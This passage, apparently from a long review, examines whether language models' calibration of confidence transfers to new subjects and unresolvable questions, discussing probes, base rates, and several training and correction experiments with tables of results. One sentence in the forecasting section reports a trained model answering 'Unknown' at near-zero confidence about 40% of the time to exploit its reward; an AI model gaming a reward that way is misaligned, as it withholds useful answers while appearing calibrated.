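The model may instead have learned to use an internal signal of whether it has memorised the answer, much as people can feel that they know a name before they recall it. On the question about Rome's population, the signal would be weak and the model would move towards 50%. The Sarajevo question never had an answer to memorise, so the signal might respond to how familiar the arguments are. The model would then give a high probability to a claim that historians have often repeated.

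Finally, the model may have become better at weighing evidence. Its probability for the Sarajevo question would then depend on what it has read about mobilisation plans and earlier crises, and would rise if someone supplied a document showing that Austria-Hungary had already decided to attack Serbia. This case offers the most hope for transfer, because there is evidence about 1914 even though the question never resolves. But the model would have learned from resolvable questions how much weight each kind of argument deserves, and similar-looking arguments may deserve less when they concern events that never happened.

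The differences are starker for the moral question about animals. A general lowering of confidence would change the model's stated probability there too, though there may be no true frequency for it to approach. Skill with evidence could help only with the factual part, such as whether the animal can anticipate its death.

These explanations can all be partly true of one model. In the main experiment by Damani and colleagues, each question required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples. A model trained only to be correct answered 63% of the questions correctly and was almost always close to certain. Its expected calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. With the calibration reward, the calibration error fell to 0.03 and the Brier score to 0.21.

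Most of that improvement did not require distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because assigning 63% confidence to every answer would have lowered the Brier score to 0.23. But the calibration reward also taught the model to distinguish them to some extent. The trained model gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. Without that reward, the rate was 50%, the same as guessing. The model may have learned to detect when a paragraph it needed was missing.

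The researchers also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Removing the analysis raised calibration error only from 0.03 to 0.09, and asking the model without calibration training for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The written analysis therefore accounts for little of the gain on these questions, though the model may do some weighing of evidence without writing it down. Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why calibration also improved on other subjects: reasoning about uncertainty may carry over, confidence had to keep adjusting as the model improved during training, and a model that produces both the answer and the confidence can use the same internal representations for each. The third explanation works only if those representations contain information about whether the model knows the answer.

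### Is there an internal signal of knowing?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness, and counted the correct answers. They then trained the model, with a small extra output, to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. Across pairs of new trivia questions, one the model could usually answer and one it usually couldn't, its prediction was higher for the first 86% of the time. Its prediction also rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the prompt, although the training questions had come without documents. Neither a general lowering of confidence nor a fixed base rate would produce that.

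But the model might have learned which questions are hard for everyone. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) into public and private parts. The public part is what any model could detect about the question, such as its subject, and the private part is whether this particular model has retrieved the answer. To separate them, one can use a different model's hidden states on the same question to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. If that works as well as using the first model's own hidden states, the prediction needed only public features.

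Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability but different training text. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Later researchers mostly use probes, simple classifiers trained to predict correctness from a model's hidden states. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained one on trivia, using only the states after the model had read the question. A classifier that saw only the question's text did slightly better on trivia, but the probe did better on every other set of questions except school mathematics. This suggests that the hidden states contain information beyond the question's subject and wording. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) checked whether word choice and length could explain its probes' success. These two features predicted whether a model's second answer would be correct little better than chance, ranking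 a correct answer above a wrong one 58.5% of the time.

The cleanest test of self-knowledge compares two answers to the same question, so that question difficulty can't explain the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran this test on models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times. When the comparison was between different questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a measure of question difficulty. They still helped separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The hidden states therefore probably contain some information about correctness beyond question difficulty, but much of what looks like self-knowledge is information about which questions are hard.

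A model may also fail to use the information it has. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained a probe to find the correct option from a model's hidden states. The probe was right more often than the model itself, so the hidden states contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

A probe that predicts correctness may be tracking something else that usually goes with it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on models' first answers, froze it, and followed its reading as a user asked again or supplied an answer. Qwen2.5-7B kept its wrong answer on 80 questions when asked again, and the reading rose on 79 of them. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer. The probe seemed to track whether the model was settled on an answer. Results from a second model gave some support, but in four others the pattern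 did not hold up with new questions, so it may be peculiar to a few models.

The number a model states may not depend much on such a signal. Tran cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction in the hidden states that predicts accuracy is nearly at right angles to the one behind stated confidence. Calibration training could strengthen the connection between the two, but good calibration on the training questions doesn't prove that it has.

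Wu and colleagues found another way a signal can be misleading. They trained a second network alongside their model to predict, at each step of a mathematical solution, whether the final answer would be right. Its prediction fell when the model reached a contradiction or began to guess, but not at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. Mistakes in mathematics often lead to a contradiction eventually, whereas an argument about Europe without the assassination can be wrong without ever leading to one.

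A developer could instead train a model to report its own tendencies accurately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat calibration as part of a broader aim of making a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour. The developer could use even the Sarajevo question for this, by rewarding the model for correctly predicting how often it would answer "yes". The resulting 70% would describe the model's own behaviour, as agreement among repeated answers does, rather than anything about 1914.

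### The same signal at a different base rate

Even if the model has a good internal signal and has learned to read it perfectly, its probabilities can be badly wrong on new questions, because the probability that a given signal implies depends on the proportion of those claims that are true.

Suppose the signal appears for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and half the claims in training are true. Out of 1,000 claims, the signal appears for 400 of the 500 true ones and 100 of the 500 false ones. Of the 500 claims with the signal, 400 are true, so the model learns to state 80% confidence when the signal appears.

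Suppose the model now gets 1,000 claims, of which only 200 are true. The signal appears for 160 of the true claims and 160 of the 800 false ones, so only half of the claims with the signal are true. If the model still assigns them 80% confidence, it is 30 points too high, even though it detects the signal as well as before.

| | Half the claims are true | A fifth of the claims are true |
|---|---|---|
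| Share true when the signal appears | 80% | 50% |
| Share true when it doesn't | 20% | 6% |
| Calibration error of a model that says 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Chance of ranking a true claim above a false one (ties count half) | 80% | 80% |

The problem in the bottom row is the easiest to miss, because a tester who checked only whether the model can tell true claims from false would find nothing wrong.

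Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The odds after seeing the signal are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is 4 here. In logits, multiplication becomes addition:

new logit = ln 4 + ln(b/(1 − b)),

where b is now the base rate. At 50%, the second term is zero and the result is 1.39, or 80%. At 20%, the second term is −1.39 and the result is 0, or 50%. Platt scaling could repair the model by subtracting 1.39 from every logit. Temperature scaling couldn't, because it would move the claims without the signal from 20% towards 50% when they should go down to 6%. But to fit the Platt correction, a developer needs some known answers, or at least the base rate.

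Something like this may explain one of Kadavath and colleagues' results. Their model trained to predict its own success on trivia was also very good at ranking arithmetic problems by whether it could solve them, but its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.19, compared with 0.04 when its training included arithmetic.

Among questions that never resolve, the base rate of true claims may depend heavily on who is asking. A quiz writer may include equal numbers of true and false claims, while people who ask a chatbot about lost history may ask mostly about legends, few of which are true. A model would then believe too many of the legends even if it judged the evidence for them exactly as it had in the quiz.

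### Would training on forecasts be too narrow?

Questions about future events are attractive for training because their answers don't exist yet when the model makes its forecast. But they may teach a narrow kind of calibration. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, an online forum thread about overconfident AI, Hua worries that being good at forecasting won't make a model well calibrated about its own work. He also doubts there will be enough forecasting data to train on.

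Some of the replies disagree about how serious the problem is. One commenter argues that a capable system could easily detect that it was overconfident about everything and lower its numbers, and that poor predictions on subjects with little data are a more plausible danger. Another says a system could correct itself on a particular class of question by collecting past cases with known answers, finding its typical errors, and adjusting for them. He expects this to fail where answers are hard to obtain.

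A common response to the worry that training is too narrow is to broaden it. A model could forecast how patients' illnesses will progress, how official statistics will change, whether clinical trials will finish, or whether a change to a program will make its tests fail. This would make it harder to earn a high reward by memorising one base rate. If a tenth of the claims on one topic are true and most of the claims on another are true, the model does better by learning to estimate the base rate from the question. That skill could also be useful for questions about legends and lost cities.

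Kadavath and colleagues found that training a model on four kinds of task, instead of trivia alone, improved its predictions of its own success on a fifth, school mathematics, though the errors in those predictions went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Any topic that developers add still needs questions with known answers. A model can learn from thousands of clinical trials how often promising early results hold up, but no collection of cases shows how often a historian's plausible argument about an alternative 1914 is right.

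## Does calibration carry over to new subjects where answers can be checked?

Researchers can approximate the problem of unresolvable questions by training a model on one subject, testing it on another, and checking the answers only afterwards. The model gets no feedback on the second subject during training, just as it would get none on what would have happened in 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo. If calibration doesn't carry over from trivia to exam questions, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to questions that never resolve. A positive result would be encouraging but far from conclusive, because the second subject's questions also have answers that can be checked.

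In an early experiment, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers. Its confidence stayed moderately well calibrated, but the change of subject was small because all the questions were still about numbers.

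### Two fields of biology, tested on a third

Igoe and colleagues tested transfer between more distant subjects, and measured calibration and discrimination separately. They collected hypotheses from three fields: how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, which genes a line of cancer cells needs to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. For each hypothesis, the model was given up to sixteen results from other experiments and estimated the probability that a withheld experiment supported it. One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib makes a certain gene more active in a line of stomach cells. In the other experiments, the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells and raised it in skin cells.

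They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and replaced its text output with a single output that gives a probability. They trained it with the logarithmic score on 32,000 hypotheses from each of two fields and tested it on 2,000 from the third. They did this three times, leaving a different field out of training each time. For comparison, they tested the original model, which wrote its probability as text, and a version trained on all three fields.

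The table splits each Brier score into the calibration term, where lower is better, and discrimination, where higher is better.

| Unseen field | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | Calibration term | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| | Discrimination | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| | Brier score | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cells need | Calibration term | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
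| | Discrimination | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| | Brier score | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Variants and traits | Calibration term | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| | Discrimination | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| | Brier score | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

On drug effects, training on all three fields lowered the calibration term by 0.124, and training on only the other two lowered it by 0.106, so the model kept 86% of the improvement without training on drug effects. It kept 64% on the genes that cells need and 58% on variants and traits. Almost none of the gain in discrimination carried over. The model kept 10% of it on drug effects and 0% on the genes that cells need. On variants and traits the figure was −7%, meaning that training on the other fields made the model slightly worse at ranking hypotheses than before.

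The figures of 58% to 86% make the transfer look a little better than it was, because the calibration term squares the gaps. Taking its square root converts it to percentage points. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency on an unseen field was then about 15 points for drug effects, 19 for the genes that cells need and 23 for variants and traits, where the model was still badly calibrated. The untrained model's gaps were 36, 29 and 34 points, and those of the model trained on everything were 6, 9 and 10, so 72%, 51% and 45% of the improvement carried over to the unseen field.

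Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25 in each field, and a model beats that only if its discrimination is larger than its calibration term. The trained model did clearly worse than 0.25 on variants and traits, scoring 0.299. On drug effects it scored 0.254, which is too close to 0.25 to show a difference. It did better only on the genes that cells need, where the untrained model could already rank the hypotheses fairly well. Training had removed some of the miscalibration that was hiding this ability.

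Igoe and colleagues conclude that the model kept the right probability scale but lacked the knowledge needed to rank hypotheses in a new field. Another result supports this for variants and traits. The model trained on all three fields gave the true outcome an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence, and sixteen pieces of evidence added only 5 percentage points. Most of its skill there was knowledge of the field, which a model couldn't have learned from drugs.

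The results for the genes that cells need are harder to explain. The fully trained model began near 50% and gained 18 points from the evidence, so it had learned to use it. Yet a model trained on the other two fields showed no gain in discrimination. Perhaps it had learned to weigh only particular kinds of measurement. This weakens the hope that training on varied subjects will teach a model a general skill with evidence that it can apply to mobilisation plans and diplomatic telegrams.

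### Every field was half true

The researchers balanced the data in all three fields so that exactly half the hypotheses had support. The original data are lopsided, so without balancing, a model could score well by always giving the more common answer. But balancing also means that a model could apply the base rate it learned in the old field to the new one, where it would still be correct.

A model that had learned only to give 50% every time would have kept more than 100% of the improvement in calibration. The model in the experiment did vary its probabilities, but part of its gain could also have come from a shift towards 50%. The set was balanced, yet before training the models' average probability tended to be away from 50%, and training moved it closer. Igoe and colleagues say that the balance may account for the transfer.

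The calibration term is at least the square of the gap between a model's average probability and the base rate. In a balanced field, a model that averages 50% has no such gap. But if only a fifth of the hypotheses had support and the model still averaged 50%, its calibration term would be at least (0.50 − 0.20)² = 0.09. That is more than the improvement that carried over to two of the three fields, and most of the improvement in the third. A model that discriminates well would lower its average if more of the hypotheses were false, but this one barely discriminated on two of its unseen fields. So the experiment shows that calibration can carry over to a new biological field when the base rate stays the same. It doesn't show what happens when the base rate changes, as in the earlier example of a signal at two base rates.

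In a second comparison, a small set of answers from the same field helped more than a large set from other fields. Igoe and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the untrained model, fitting the method's two parameters on 1,000 hypotheses from a field and testing it on the other 1,000. It scored 0.245 on drug effects, 0.209 on the genes that cells need and 0.240 on variants and traits. All three scores beat those of the model trained on 64,000 hypotheses from the other two fields. This method cannot be used on questions about the population of ancient Rome or the outbreak of war in 1914, because there are no answers from the same subject to fit it on.

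The result may also depend on the version of the model, since the transfer experiment tested only one of three. The other two write their probability as text, one with written reasoning and one without. When trained on all three fields, these had a calibration error of about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the tested version. The version without written reasoning also adjusted its probabilities better in response to new evidence. On average, its changes needed shrinking to 89% of their size to match the outcomes, compared with 41% for the tested version. Calibration might therefore carry over better with either text version.

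### From mathematics to obscure facts

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, only on mathematics problems, using the reward they derived by averaging over users with different thresholds. They then tested it much further from its training subject, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that even the largest models often get wrong.

They tried two sources of confidence, the percentage the model stated and the second network they had trained alongside it to predict whether its answer would be right. In the table, BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Calibration error is a smoothed version that doesn't depend on bins, and "ranking" is how often a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one.

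| Source of confidence | Calibration error, BeyondAIME | Calibration error, SimpleQA | Ranking, SimpleQA | Brier score, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.632 | 0.821 | 56% | 0.762 |
| Stated, after training | 0.177 | 0.459 | 70% | 0.341 |
| Second network | 0.061 | 0.665 | 73% | 0.525 |

Training on mathematics nearly halved the model's error on factual questions and made it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues say this proves that calibration is a skill a model can learn independently of factual knowledge.

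The absolute numbers are less impressive. The trained model answered 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. If nearly all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 52%. Assigning 50% confidence to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the model's, and assigning 6% would have given 0.055. The researchers treated any confidence below 50% as a refusal to answer. By that rule, the model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 54% of the questions, up from 14% before training. Refusing every question would have scored 94%.

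They describe its calibration error as comparable to that of much larger models. It is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but above Grok-4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098. These models also got about half the questions right, so their errors are not directly comparable to its error.

Some of the improvement may not come from the calibration reward. Training for correct answers in mathematics without that reward also lowered the error on BeyondAIME, from 0.632 to 0.560. The SimpleQA comparison doesn't include the stated confidence of a model trained that way, so it can't show how much the calibration reward added.

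The second network shows the risk of choosing a method by its results in the subject it was trained on. It was much better calibrated than the other network on BeyondAIME but much worse on SimpleQA, even though it ranked SimpleQA answers slightly better. Its probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't match how often the answers were right.

This is close to the reverse of the biology result, where calibration carried over and discrimination didn't. One likely reason is that the share of right answers fell from about 40% on BeyondAIME to 6% on SimpleQA, while half of the biologists' hypotheses were true throughout. The tasks also differed. In the mathematics experiment the model judged its own answers, and a signal of whether it knows something could be useful on any subject. In biology it judged someone else's hypothesis, which takes knowledge of the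 field. A question about Sarajevo has no stored answer, so it is more like the biology task.

### From the news to exams, and to 2028

Forecasting questions are uncertain for everyone, so training on them might be better preparation for unanswerable questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a training set called OpenForesight from about 248,000 news articles. A language model turned each article into questions about events that hadn't happened when the forecast was due, and other models checked and edited them. One question their method produced was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B on the final set of about 52,000 questions, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

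Their experiments show how a model can become calibrated without becoming useful. They first used Damani and colleagues' reward, which is a point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. The model then answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess at low confidence earned very little. Adding another point for correct answers cut this to about 4% without worsening the Brier score.

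Chandak and colleagues tested the trained model on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), with no articles to consult. Its calibration improved on all three. These tests cover different subjects from the training questions, and the change is more varied than the move from mathematics to SimpleQA. But in all three, as in training, the model gives a confidence level for an answer that is either right or wrong.

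Training carried over less well to a new question format than to these new subjects. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction market, and another on 20,000 open-ended questions drawn from Forbes articles. They tested both on open-ended questions about events reported in the Guardian, using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and a forecaster with zero confidence scores zero. The original model scored −0.009. Training on open-ended questions raised this to 0.086, while training on yes/no questions raised it only to 0.004. Open-ended training also didn't improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

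The two training sets also differed in source and in the years they covered, so the form of the question may not be the whole explanation. Still, a model might be calibrated when asked how many people lived in Rome but not when asked whether it was more than 800,000, or the reverse.

Chandak and colleagues went one step closer to questions without answers. They took yes/no questions due to resolve as late as 2028 and checked whether the model's probabilities for related questions fitted together. One measure is how much a bettor could be sure of winning by exploiting the mismatches. It fell from 0.031 to 0.026 after training, or 15%. A second, statistical measure fell by only 4%. (Their main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, but the detailed results in the same paper give the smaller figures.)

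The average also includes a worse result on the simplest of the ten checks, which tests whether the probabilities of a question and its denial add up to 100%. The bettor's sure winnings on this check rose from 0.043 to 0.063. The probability of two events both happening, however, became much more consistent with their separate probabilities. Even perfect scores on all ten checks would have shown only that the forecasts for 2028 were coherent.

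### A correction that made forecasts worse

Corrections applied to a finished model's scores can go wrong more badly. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions from four collections. It got 83% right on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 75% on the harder MMLU-Pro, 62% on TriviaQA, and 21% on PopQA, which asks for facts about particular people, places and works. They asked the model in a separate prompt whether each answer was correct, and used its probability for "True" as the starting score.

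They then fitted corrections on one collection and applied them unchanged to the others. The plain correction sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. If 60% of the answers scored around 95% are right, the correction changes those scores to 60%.

The other corrections use multicalibration, which aims for calibration within many overlapping groups as well as overall. The method finds the group and score where the stated probability is furthest from the share of right answers, giving more weight to larger groups. It replaces the score with that share and repeats the process until the remaining gaps are small. One version groups questions by topic. Another groups answers by ten features of the reasoning the model wrote before answering, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats two answers as plausible, or takes back an earlier claim.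 A different language model checks the reasoning for these features without seeing the original question or the correct answer.

The table gives Brier scores for MMLU and PopQA. The percentages show how many answers were right.

| Tested on | Correction fitted on | No correction | Plain | By topic | By reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (83%) | MMLU-Pro (75%) | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
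| MMLU (83%) | TriviaQA (62%) | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| MMLU (83%) | PopQA (21%) | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 |
| PopQA (21%) | TriviaQA (62%) | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 |
| PopQA (21%) | MMLU-Pro (75%) | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 |
| PopQA (21%) | MMLU (83%) | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 |

The plain correction fitted on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439. Most answers on PopQA are wrong, even those the model scores highly, so a correction fitted there lowers scores, which does harm on MMLU, where most answers are right. The correction can be fitted on one of the four collections and applied to another in twelve ways. In five of them, all involving PopQA, the plain correction did worse than no correction. Moving it between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where the model does about equally well, did little harm.

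The scores suggest that the plain correction learned little beyond the base rate. Stating 83% for every MMLU answer would score 0.139, and the plain correction fitted on MMLU itself scored 0.137. Stating PopQA's 21% for every MMLU answer would score 0.526. Most of the drop from 0.233 to 0.137 came from matching MMLU's base rate, which doesn't carry over to other sets of questions, so someone who saw only the MMLU result could mistake the drop for a large gain in self-knowledge.

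Corrections based on the model's reasoning carried over much better than topic-based ones, beating them in all twelve transfers. They did worse than no correction only once, narrowly, when moved from PopQA to MMLU. Combining topics and reasoning worked better than reasoning alone on the collection used to fit the correction, but worse in eleven of the twelve transfers.

In one MMLU example, the model's reasoning helped identify miscalibration that the topic-based correction missed. Among computer-security answers that the correction put at 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76% and 75% were right. But only 50% were right when the model had treated several options as plausible, compared with 91% of the rest. Overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second cancelled out in the average.

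A feature such as "treats two answers as plausible" means the same thing in trivia and in an exam, whereas topics learned from trivia may not match the exam's topics. Such features may also help with the base rate. If a collection is harder, the model's reasoning probably shows more hesitation, and a correction based on hesitation lowers the probabilities even when nobody knows how many answers are right. This adjustment is only partial. Applied to MMLU, the reasoning-based correction from PopQA scored 0.240, far worse than the 0.139 from giving every answer a probability of 83%, the share that were right.

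When a model argues for two answers to a trivia question, it has usually failed to remember the right one. Such hesitation may not mean the same thing when the question is whether the First World War would have happened without the assassination in Sarajevo. A good historian will always argue for both answers to that question, even when the evidence strongly favours one. A correction fitted on trivia would therefore lower the model's confidence on nearly all such questions, however good its reasons.

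### Changes that nobody has tried

Each of these experiments changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change made calibration worse. None of them kept the subject fixed and varied only the share of true claims. This would be easy in biology, where the researchers could add unsupported hypotheses back to the unseen field until only a fifth had support, then test the same trained model again.

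The recent experiments also rely mainly on one family of open models, Qwen3, with 4 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They provide little evidence about whether much larger models would transfer calibration to new subjects better.

Evidence is also lacking for long delays. Chandak and colleagues tested models on questions that resolved between May and August 2025, and accuracy and Brier scores got gradually worse each month. The questions running to 2028 were tested only for consistency, and a forecast of sea level in 2300 is a much longer extrapolation.

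All the test questions concern ordinary facts, and none are vague or moral. Some counterfactual questions could be tested too, at least for groups. In a randomised medical trial, the untreated patients show roughly what would have happened to the treated ones without treatment. One could train a model on ordinary medical forecasts, then ask it how many of the treated patients would have recovered anyway. That would test whether calibration carries over from forecasts to counterfactuals, though with far better records than historians have for 1914.

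A subtler gap comes from how researchers choose their questions. Chandak and colleagues rejected 60% of the questions their system first wrote, most often because the article didn't settle the answer clearly. This is sensible because unclear answers make a bad training signal, and exam writers do much the same. But it means that models are both trained and tested on clear questions, and never on the kind that researchers and exam writers reject.

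A better experiment would train a model on questions that people settled quickly and test it on ones that stayed open for decades, such as whether continents move. The model would have to be trained only on text written before those long-open questions were settled, or it would reproduce the accepted answers.

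## How much does miscalibration vary by topic?

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 1,000 answers about rivers and 1,000 answers about elections. It gets 900 of the river answers and 700 of the election answers right, which is 80% overall, so a tester who pools the questions finds perfect calibration. But the model is underconfident about rivers and overconfident about elections, by ten percentage points each.

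The perfect average also depends on the mix of questions. If three-quarters of them had been about elections, only 75% of the answers would have been right. For someone who asks only about elections, the error is the full ten points.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic pair of topics, US state capitals and citations for theorems in functional analysis. A model could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet be perfectly calibrated overall.

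The transfer experiments changed a model, or corrected its scores, using one subject and then tested it on another. A simpler approach is to measure how an unchanged model's calibration error varies by topic. If it varies a lot among topics with known answers, we can infer little from a good average about how far to trust the model's 70% on the Sarajevo question.

### Hard questions and easy ones

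Michael and colleagues found that eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but their calibration varied by topic. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. They were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension questions, where they did well. The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

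The difficulty of the logic puzzles may matter here, rather than their subject. The test in which models guessed a hypothetical person's age at death separates difficulty from subject, because the subject stays the same while the allowed margin of error changes. The models were far too confident when the guess had to be within a year, but underconfident when it only had to be within 20 years, averaging 80.5% confidence when the true chance of being right was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true chance rose by 82 percentage points and the models' confidence by only 46.

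Psychologists found this pattern in people decades ago and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right, so it varies less than that chance does. This makes confidence too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, without any special bias about logic or science.

Some models adjust their confidence to difficulty much better than others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence stayed the same as accuracy fell, and a slope of 0 that confidence fell as much as accuracy did. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.732, while the five models trained to reason before answering averaged 0.168.

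More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration, though. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' stated confidence before and after they solved a problem. On logic problems, Claude's confidence was substantially less well calibrated afterwards.

### Six kinds of forecast

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 25 forecasting questions in each of six categories. The questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites and were about events between January and July 2025, all after the models' training data ended. The table shows expected calibration error when the models had no news articles to consult.

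| Category | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Politics | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Finance | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Technology | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Sports | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

GPT-5's calibration error was almost three times as large on sports as on geopolitics, but 25 questions are too few to say much about any one category. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who assigned each of the probabilities 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to five claims would have an expected calibration error of about 0.16 on those 25 claims by chance alone. GPT-5's error of 0.09 on geopolitics is lower than that forecaster would usually get, so some of the spread between categories is probably luck.

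GPT-4.1's figures have a different problem. It got 88% of the geopolitics questions right, yet its Brier score there was 0.40. That is impossible if its probabilities agreed with its yes/no answers. A right answer could then add at most 0.25 to the average and a wrong one at most 1, for a maximum of

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

The models were prompted to give an answer and a "confidence". In one published example a model answers "no" with 0.85, and in another the answer is "no" with 0.34. The first number looks like confidence in the answer, and the second looks like the probability of "yes". Some answers were probably scored using the wrong interpretation, which would make a model look badly calibrated when it wasn't. Karkar and Chopra don't report whether the errors were overconfidence or underconfidence.

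Their results do suggest that extra information can help on one topic and hurt on another. With up to ten news extracts per question, GPT-5's calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.14 on finance and rose from 0.23 to 0.30 on technology, though luck could also account for changes of this size. The published reasoning shows one way news can mislead. A model correctly answered "no" when asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, but switched to "yes" after reading headlines that such a rise was likely.

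The same category can also contain different questions in different tests. The four models got between 48% and 60% of the sports questions right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi, Claude Opus 4.5 got 76% of the sports questions right, with a Brier score of 0.193, close to its 0.172 on elections. Claude Opus 4.5 was newer than the four models, but the questions were also different, and predicting whether the favourite will win is much easier than predicting the exact score.

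Miscalibration varies by model as well as by topic. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was neither.

### Three fields of one science

The biology test has 2,000 questions per field, so chance affects its results much less. Igoe and colleagues gave it to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without extra training. In the table, "ranking" is how often a supported hypothesis got a higher probability than an unsupported one. The last column shows the Brier score after Platt scaling, fitted separately in each field.

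| Field | Model | Calibration error | Ranking | Brier score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 69% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 70% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Genes that cells need | Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 80% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 80% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Variants and traits | Claude Opus 5 | 0.08 | 76% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.18 | 71% | 0.26 | 0.22 |

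Claude Opus 5's probabilities were typically off by 33 percentage points on questions about drug effects and 8 on questions about variants and traits. It ranked hypotheses best on questions about which genes cells need, but its Brier score there was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%.

The last column shows how much the errors differed between fields. Correcting Claude Opus 5's scores improved them greatly in two fields and hardly at all in the third. A correction that raised its probabilities enough for drug effects would probably have made them worse for variants and traits.

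Overall, the models' probabilities were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. This seems to contradict the usual finding. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), for example, reports that models are generally too sure of their answers, right or wrong.

Part of the contradiction comes from how researchers record the forecasts. If a model gives each of 100 hypotheses a 20% chance of being supported, and 40 are supported, its probabilities are 20 points too low. The same forecasts are 20 points overconfident when recorded as confidence in the favoured answer, "no support", because the model gave that answer an 80% chance and it was right 60% of the time.

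Another difference is whose claim the model is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. In biology, the hypothesis always came from someone else. But this can't fully explain the difference, because when Michael and colleagues had models judge ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, the models still judged too many to be true.

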